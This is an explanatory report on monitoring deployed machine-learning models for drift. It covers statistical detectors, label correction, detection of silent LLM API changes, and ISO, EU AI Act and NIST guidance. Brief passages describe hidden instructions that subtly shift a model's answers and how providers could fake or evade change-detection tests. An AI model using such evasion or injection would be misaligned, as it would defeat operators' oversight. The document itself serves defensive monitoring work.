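Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor raises an alarm when a model's error rate has clearly risen, but it needs correct answers. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces these answers with predictions from a second model, trained to estimate the size of the first model's error on each input. Estimating the error can be easier than the original task, because the second model may only need to recognise the groups on which the first does badly.

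The second model's estimates were poor, typically explaining less than 30% of the variation in errors. Amoukou and colleagues therefore use them only to flag cases that probably have a large error. With labelled data from before deployment, they choose a threshold at which no more than 20% of the flags are false. The monitor then tracks

$$\text{share flagged in use}-\text{share falsely flagged before deployment},$$

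minus a margin for sampling error. If it originally flagged 10% of cases and 2 percentage points of these were false, then 8% of cases were correctly flagged as having a large error. If it now flags 16%, it assumes that at least 14% have a large error.

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the average share of false flags is no higher after deployment than before. If false flags rose from 2 to 8 percentage points in this example, flagged cases with large errors would still make up only 8% of all cases, so the alarm would be false. An epidemic could cause this, because the second model might flag every scan with a shadow even though most of the diagnoses are now right. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption was usually violated only slightly in their experiments, but an operator without labels can't check this. The monitor can also miss a real problem. If a hospital changes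 its definition of a disease but the scans stay the same, the monitor won't detect the change because the second model's predictions don't change.

In 7,273 simulated changes to four datasets, the monitor detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results are not strictly comparable, because Amoukou and colleagues judged each version by what it would have done with the correct answers. By that standard, 2,971 of the changes counted as harmful for the first version and 1,218 for the simpler one.

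They also used one definition of harm for both in a test on US census data, where models trained in one state in 2014 predicted incomes in other states and later years. The monitor detected 48% of the changes that raised the error rate, with about 2% false alarms, while the simpler version detected 1%. An alarm was therefore good evidence of a problem, but the model could also have become less accurate without one.

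### Ignoring changes the model can handle

A monitor is more useful if it ignores harmless changes in the inputs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The monitor doesn't need to raise an alarm if the hospital starts to treat more young adults, who have a low risk and were common in the training data. The arrival of much older patients, or of a new microbe that is dangerous to children, would justify an alarm.

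Their main monitor needs the correct answer for each case, though the answer can arrive after the prediction. It measures how far the prediction was from that answer and calculates a conformal p-value, which is the share of earlier cases with an error at least as large. If nothing has changed, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The monitor multiplies a running product by

$$1+\epsilon(p-0.5)$$

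for each case, with $\epsilon$ set to −1, 0 or 1 on the basis of earlier cases. With $\epsilon=-1$, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the product by 1.45 and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55, so a series of unusually large errors leads to an alarm. As in other sequential tests, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most one divided by the threshold.

A second monitor watches only the inputs and needs no answers. When it detects a change, the main monitor starts to weight the earlier cases. If patients under 30 have become twice as common, each earlier patient of that age counts about twice as much in the p-value. The two monitors together suggest a cause:

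| Monitor of inputs | Main monitor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A change in inputs that the weights can correct for |
| Alarm | Alarm | A change in inputs too large to correct for |
| No alarm | Alarm | A change in the right answers for familiar inputs |

Without correct answers, only the monitor of inputs works, and it can't distinguish the first two explanations or detect the third.

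Prinster and colleagues tested the method on small pictures, some of which they had brightened. An unweighted monitor raised an alarm after a very mild change that left more than half of the pictures unaltered. The weighted monitor raised one only at the strongest brightness level, which left 30% unaltered. On three datasets of numerical records, it detected changes in the right answers after 116 to 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. But an alarm doesn't prove that the model has become worse, because the monitor can also set $\epsilon$ to 1 and react to a series of unusually small errors.

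The first four versions of the paper omitted an assumption from the theorem behind the false-alarm guarantee. The missing assumption is that each new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. The researchers found the omission while using the language model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. They report that it doesn't affect the practical claims or experiments, because the assumption automatically holds for the kind of change they monitor.

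### Correcting 20,000 conversations with 400 labels

Operators can avoid most assumptions about the change if people label even a small random sample of current cases. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes how to combine such a sample with automatic predictions for a much larger number of cases. For an average, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde x_j)}_{\text{predictions for all cases}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)}_{\text{correction from the labels}},$$

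where $f$ is the automatic prediction, the $\tilde x_j$ are the $N$ unlabelled cases, and $y_i$ is a person's label for one of the $n$ others. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the same formula to surveys, where a few human answers correct a language model's simulated ones.

Suppose an automatic judge flags 6% of a chatbot's 20,000 conversations in a week as harmful. People label another 400, chosen at random, and find that 28 (7%) are harmful, while the judge flags 20 of the same 400 (5%). The judge's rate is 2 percentage points too low in the sample, so adding 2 points to its 6% for the week gives a corrected estimate of 8%. This is higher than the 7% from the labels alone because the judge flagged 5% of the sample but 6% of the week's conversations, which suggests that the sample contained a slightly smaller share of harmful conversations than the week as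 a whole.

How much the judge improves precision depends on how often it and the people disagree about individual conversations. If the judge missed 11 harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 3, the 95% margin of error is 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 for the labels alone. To get the same margin without the judge, people would have to label more than 700 conversations. If the judge missed 20 and wrongly flagged 12, it would still have flagged 20 in total, and the estimate would still be 8%. But the margin would be 2.8 points, which is wider than with the labels alone.

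*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by multiplying the judge's predictions by a weight $\eta$, which it adjusts to their quality. With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. Zhang and colleagues use the same weight in their prediction-powered monitor. To keep the limit on false alarms valid, they must set the weight for each step using only earlier data. The limit then holds regardless of how good the predictions are. They criticise methods that use no labels for relying on assumptions that are hard to check and for needing many cases to detect a change.

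This approach also handles changes in the judge's error rates, which can mislead an operator who corrects every week's results with last year's labels. But the labelled cases have to be a random sample. If people label only conversations that users reported, the correction fits reported conversations and may be far too large for the rest. For a loan model, the correction also has to wait until the borrowers in the sample have repaid or defaulted.

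### Has the provider changed the model?

Some online services report the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model gives to the most likely next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses these numbers to detect changes. The monitor repeatedly sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the reported values. Even an unchanged model's values vary slightly, because other users' requests and the hardware affect the calculation. The monitor therefore compares averages from two periods:

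$$S=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}|\bar a_i-\bar b_i|,$$

where $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are token $i$'s average log probabilities and $k$ is the number of tokens. To find out whether $S$ is unusually large, the tester shuffles the replies between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large.

The researchers compared this method with two others on 290 altered versions of five open models. Some alterations were tiny, such as a single step of extra training. The table gives each method's AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing:

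| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparing longer answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The confidence intervals for the first two scores overlap, so the new method's main advantage over the algebra questions is its lower cost.

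Because the cost was low, the researchers could check 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for over four months. An endpoint is one provider's version of one model. They compared each 24-hour period with the one before it and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The 37 suspected changes occurred at 29 endpoints, an average of about 0.9 changes per monitored endpoint per year. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

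When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real or how many smaller changes the strict rule missed.

This method detects a change in the model or the software that runs it, not a loss of robustness. In one of the 37 cases, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens. The test could also raise an alarm when a provider repairs a known weakness, and it would miss a new jailbreak against an unchanged model. Providers can also easily block the test or fake its result. It needs log probabilities, which were reported by only 23% of the reachable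 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. A provider could also recognise the test's prompt, the letter "x", and send the old reply.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes a monitor that needs only the text of the reply. When two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely answer, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other even with randomness turned off, and a tiny change to the model can make it give the same one every time. The monitor finds prompts with such ties by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those that get different answers. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and collects three new answers to each at every check. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a $(1/4)^5$, or about 0.1%, chance of giving three identical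 answers to each of the five prompts.

At the same GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year for an AUROC of 0.9, compared with $67 for 0.88 with the best earlier text-only method. Log probabilities are still cheaper where they are available. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the provider Together AI's public notice that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model.

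In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compare features of longer texts, such as vocabulary and emotional tone. They had language models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and short posts, and found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could distinguish between models by comparing these features. They also explored using the test to detect attacks in which hidden instructions make a model's answers slightly more positive or negative overall. Each answer can look normal on its own, so an operator who reads them one at a time may not notice the attack.

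## What do standards and laws require, and what is done in practice?

Standards bodies and lawmakers have begun to require robustness testing and monitoring. ISO describes these requirements in most detail in its December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, which covers statistical tests of neural networks. ISO circulated the draft for comment, so the final text may differ.

### From first design to retirement

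The draft divides a system's life into stages. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and the table shows which is which:

| Stage | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| Inception | Choose robustness metrics and thresholds and justify them. Any threshold still missing must follow during design, based on a first performance test. |
| Design and development | Describe the data, and set new thresholds for newly discovered risks. |
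| Verification and validation | Test each part of the intended domain against its own threshold, with disturbances one at a time where possible and in meaningful combinations. |
| Deployment | Check whether new hardware, software or numerical precision breaks a threshold (recommended). |
| Operation | Regularly collect data that represent current use, and test against the same thresholds. |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the original tests, and document how the network and its domain have changed. |
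| Retirement | Make a final assessment to inform the design of the replacement (recommended). |

If a network continues to learn during use, the organisation must test each updated version on both the new and the previous data.

Setting thresholds in advance prevents a developer from seeing a poor result and then deciding that it is good enough. But the developer chooses the threshold, and ISO suggests no values. An organisation could meet the standard with a 20% failure rate if it can justify that rate in its documents. The word "meaningful" also leaves room for judgement, which is reasonable because 15 kinds of image corruption form 105 pairs, and few organisations could test them all.

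The check at deployment should be required, not just recommended, because some language models have refused far less often after their numerical precision was reduced. During operation, the organisation must use its risk assessment to decide how often to test. ISO adds only that high-risk uses need more frequent tests, so one organisation might test every week and another every year.

### Eight failures in 200 tests

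When a test compares the rate of failures with a threshold, ISO's draft counts the system as robust if "the measured failure rate is lower than that threshold". The draft has similar rules for drops in performance and for estimated probabilities of failure. None of these rules requires a confidence interval or a minimum number of tests. Confidence intervals appear only in an example that retrains a model on resampled data to show how much its performance depends on the training set.

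Suppose a system must fail fewer than 5% of 200 tests to pass, and it fails 8, or 4%. It passes, but the 95% Wilson interval for its failure rate runs from about 2.0% to 7.7%, so the true rate may well be above 5%. A system with a true failure rate of 6% would pass this test about 23% of the time.

A stricter rule would require the upper confidence limit, instead of the measured failure rate, to be below the threshold. With a one-sided 95% limit, a system could fail at most 4 of 200 tests. This protects users but often rejects good systems. One with a true failure rate of 3% would pass only 28% of the time. With 1,000 tests and at most 38 failures allowed, it would pass about 94% of the time. The stricter rule therefore gives developers a reason to run larger tests, while under ISO's rule a borderline system is more likely to pass a small test than a large one.

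The same rule causes false alarms during operation. If the true failure rate stays at 4% and the organisation tests 200 new cases every month, the measured rate will reach 5% or more in about 28% of months. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 98%. The draft allows an organisation to add an interval before release and a sequential test afterwards, but requires neither.

### The EU's AI Act

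The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. These include systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and education, and AI in products such as medical devices. Article 15 requires them to perform consistently throughout their life and to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Providers, the companies that develop the systems or put them on the market, can use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. If a system continues to learn, providers must limit feedback loops, in which its biased outputs influence its later inputs. Article 15 also covers deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, but it sets no numerical limits.

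Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. They must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, and each provider needs a written plan for it. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers no longer have to follow a European Commission template for this plan. That saves paperwork but makes providers' plans harder to compare.

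The Digital Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 72 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, but in practice it probably depends on the same dates, because the rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed.

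The delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to write standards that show providers how to comply (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). But the new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, providers will have to decide for themselves what "as resilient as possible" means.

According to Legal 500, the Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems for public authorities face a stricter rule. This exemption spares companies from redesigning old products, but it is poorly suited to robustness drift. A jailbreak detector that nobody updates can miss more attacks every month, yet it stays outside the Act because it hasn't been updated.

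Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. A manufacturer that later retrains the model within the plan's limits and tests it as agreed doesn't need to submit a new application. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA also encouraged manufacturers to plan how they would monitor performance in use. A change plan can't replace such monitoring, because a hospital's patients and scanners can change while the model stays the same.

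### Spain's guide

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to the robustness requirements of Article 15. It isn't binding, and AESIA planned to revise it after the Omnibus, but it is much more specific than the Act. AESIA recommends that providers document a minimum acceptable value for each robustness metric and update the documentation after every retraining. They should also build dashboards that show the metrics to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers need enough training to notice and report a decline.

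If the system can't maintain the minimum values, it should alert a human operator. AESIA also wants it to be able to shut down automatically if nobody responds within a time considered safe. The provider should keep a record of each problem, its cause, how well the repair worked, and whether it was temporary or permanent.

One of AESIA's examples is a system that helps police detect false crime reports. To test it, the provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, changes 5% of the words at random and checks whether the classification is stable. During use, police officers correct the system's mistakes, and the provider adds anonymised copies of those reports to the training data. But officers will miss some mistakes, so estimating the error rate would still require them to investigate a random sample of reports.

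The guide's annex on uncertainty concerns the uncertainty of a model's individual outputs. A provider could follow the annex's advice on calibration and still not know the margin of error of the robustness score that it compares with the minimum value.

### What practitioners told NIST

In the United States, NIST has asked practitioners what makes monitoring difficult. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report also known as NIST AI 800-4, describe three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. The report sorts monitoring into six categories:

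- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service.
- **Human factors:** how people interact with it, and whether it is transparent to them.
- **Security:** whether it is vulnerable to attack or misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and other rules.
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether it has wide effects on people's wellbeing.

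Robustness falls into at least two of these categories, functionality (such as a drop in accuracy on foggy photographs) and security (such as a rise in successful jailbreaks). If different teams are responsible for functionality and security, neither may notice that the same update caused both problems.

One participant complained that measuring and recording the uncertainty of monitoring results is "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Rao and colleagues did not measure how common this problem is, but the complaint is consistent with the ISO draft, which lets an organisation monitor a system for years without calculating an interval. Other participants asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and said it was often unclear what to measure.

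The workshops also left open how often to monitor. Participants asked whether "continuous" monitoring really has to be continuous, and whether a schedule or particular events should trigger a new test. An operator needs to test each update before it goes live, and also needs scheduled tests because users and attackers can change without notice.

### What organisations do

The broadest picture of monitoring in practice comes from *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a November 2026 review of 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from outside academic publishing. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) found that software now does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do most of the work of choosing metrics, setting thresholds and finding causes.

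Organisations seem to monitor what they can easily measure. In the review's sources, the most commonly monitored properties were operational performance (such as speed and cost), changes in the inputs, safety, and changes in the distribution of predictions. Only two sources covered monitoring for concept drift, a change in the correct outputs for given inputs, which operators can't detect reliably without labels. Robustness isn't one of the review's 15 categories of monitored properties. The closest categories are predictive performance and safety, which includes attacks.

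There is little evidence that the available tools work. Of the 78 sources that described a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of 50 sources were websites advertising tools. One vendor said more than 4,000 teams used its product, but that doesn't show how many failures the product detects or how often its alarms are false.

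The review counts publications, so it can't show what share of organisations monitor their models. Of its 94 sources, 39 are vendors' websites, which describe what companies can buy. That may be more than most companies use. The 16 practitioner studies, mainly interviews and surveys, are closer to daily work and describe problems such as badly chosen thresholds that produce too many false alarms.

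The most common difficulty, reported by 31 of the 94 sources, was finding which part of a system had caused a problem. For example, a chatbot's wrong answer can come from the model, from a document it retrieved or from the software that passed the document on. No source covered all five layers of a system, from data preparation to the effects on users, and only eight covered four.

### After an alarm

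When an alarm goes off, the operator has to decide whether it is real and whether to restrict the system in the meantime. If a fault raises the failure rate from 4% to 10% in one month out of 20, only about one alarm in six from the monthly test of 200 cases with a 5% threshold is real. If a second test on 200 new cases also crosses the threshold, the probability of a real fault rises to about 40%.

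Restricting the system makes sense when

$$P(\text{fault})\times\text{daily harm from a fault}>\text{daily cost of the restriction}.$$

Suppose a real fault would cause €10,000 of harm a day, and switching off the affected feature costs €2,000 a day. After the first alarm, the expected harm is about €1,600 a day, which is less than the cost of switching the feature off, so the operator can leave it on while running the second test. If the second test also crosses the threshold, the expected harm rises to about €4,000 a day and the operator should switch the feature off. If a fault could kill someone, even the first alarm would justify a restriction.

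AESIA's automatic shutdown extends the same reasoning to cases where the operator doesn't respond. But with a monitor that raises a false alarm in more than a quarter of months, the shutdown would often switch off a working system. So it is suitable only if false alarms are rare and the organisation has a fallback, such as staff who can take over the task.

The right repair depends on the cause. Naveed and colleagues suggest that organisations prepare a list that matches causes to responses, such as disconnecting a faulty data source, returning to an earlier version, switching to a backup model or retraining. Returning to an earlier version works well if an update caused the problem, but helps less if users or attackers have changed. In the earlier example of the chatbot whose failure rate rose from 5% to 12%, January's model failed on 9% of July's cases, so returning to it would have undone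 less than half of the increase. An old version may also contain weaknesses that the update fixed.

Retraining can adapt a model to new inputs, but it can also make the model less robust. The hardened malware detectors, for example, became more accurate but easier to attack after ordinary updates. The operator therefore has to repeat the whole robustness test on the retrained model, including a new search for attacks. Testing only the cases that caused the alarm would show whether the developers had fixed those cases, but little about how the model handles others.

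Chance can also make a useless repair look successful. If the true failure rate is 4% and one month's test happens to show 6%, the next month's test will probably show a lower rate even if the repair did nothing. To see whether a repair worked, the operator should run the old and repaired versions on the same new cases.

AESIA also recommends canary deployment, in which the provider releases a new version to a small group of users first. This limits the damage if the new version is faulty, but it reveals little about rare failures. If a chatbot has 20,000 conversations a week and 1% of them go to the new version, a week without a serious failure shows only that the rate of such failures is probably below 1.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 15 weeks without a serious failure, and someone would have to check every conversation with the new version.

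Naveed and colleagues propose introducing automatic responses gradually. The software would first recommend an action, then carry it out with a person's approval, and act alone only after its choices had proved correct. The researchers also want organisations to record whether a problem returned and whether the repair caused new ones. Few sources in their review described any automatic response, and the responses described were mainly blocking harmful outputs or retraining the model.

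### Cost, privacy and responsibility

Participants in NIST's workshops described the cost of thorough monitoring as a barrier, and one said that customers have no incentive to pay for it as an extra feature unless they are convinced of its value. Operators can avoid part of this cost by using cheap automatic checks to detect when a model has changed, and running the expensive tests only then. Naveed and colleagues found 14 sources that offered ways to reduce the cost, compared with 8 that described it as a problem.

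The cost of human labels is harder to reduce. If a person needs two minutes to judge a conversation, labelling 400 a week takes about 13 hours. A large company can afford this, but a small charity that runs an advice chatbot may not be able to. The charity could label 100 conversations a week and accept a margin of error twice as wide, or limit the chatbot to topics where mistakes do little harm.

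Monitoring also means that somebody may read what users wrote, which can be very private in a therapy app or a hospital. Rao and colleagues cite research in which automatic filters for personal data missed most of the sensitive content in sexually explicit conversations. Operators can reduce how much people read, because tests with artificial noise, a fixed set of harmful prompts or a new search for attacks need no user data. Only tests on current use need it, and a random sample of 400 out of 20,000 conversations exposes 2% of them.

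Further protection for users makes monitoring less informative. Reporting only summary statistics protects users but makes individual failures hard to investigate. Asking for consent is fairer to users, but those who agree may use the system differently from those who refuse, in which case the measured failure rate describes only those who agree. Where the law allows it, operators can reduce this bias by having trained staff review a small random sample under strict access rules.

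Unclear responsibility may be the hardest of these problems to solve. Workshop participants asked who should monitor a system and who has to repair it, and 30 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review reported unclear roles or missing skills. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic tool from a company that built it on another firm's language model. The hospital would learn which diagnoses were wrong but might not hear when the firm updated the model, and the firm would have no contact with patients. The company that built the tool could connect the wrong diagnoses to an update, but only if both the hospital and the firm shared what they knew.

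The AI Act gives the main duty to the provider, here the company that sells the tool, and AESIA expects the hospital to watch the dashboards and report errors. Naveed and colleagues recommend that organisations also decide who is responsible for each monitor, who investigates its alarms and who can approve a repair. The hospital's contracts would have to require the company to announce updates in advance and the hospital to return confirmed diagnoses for a random sample of patients. Contracts can't solve the problem for models with openly published weights, because anyone can download and alter such a model, and its developer can't monitor all the copies or recall them.
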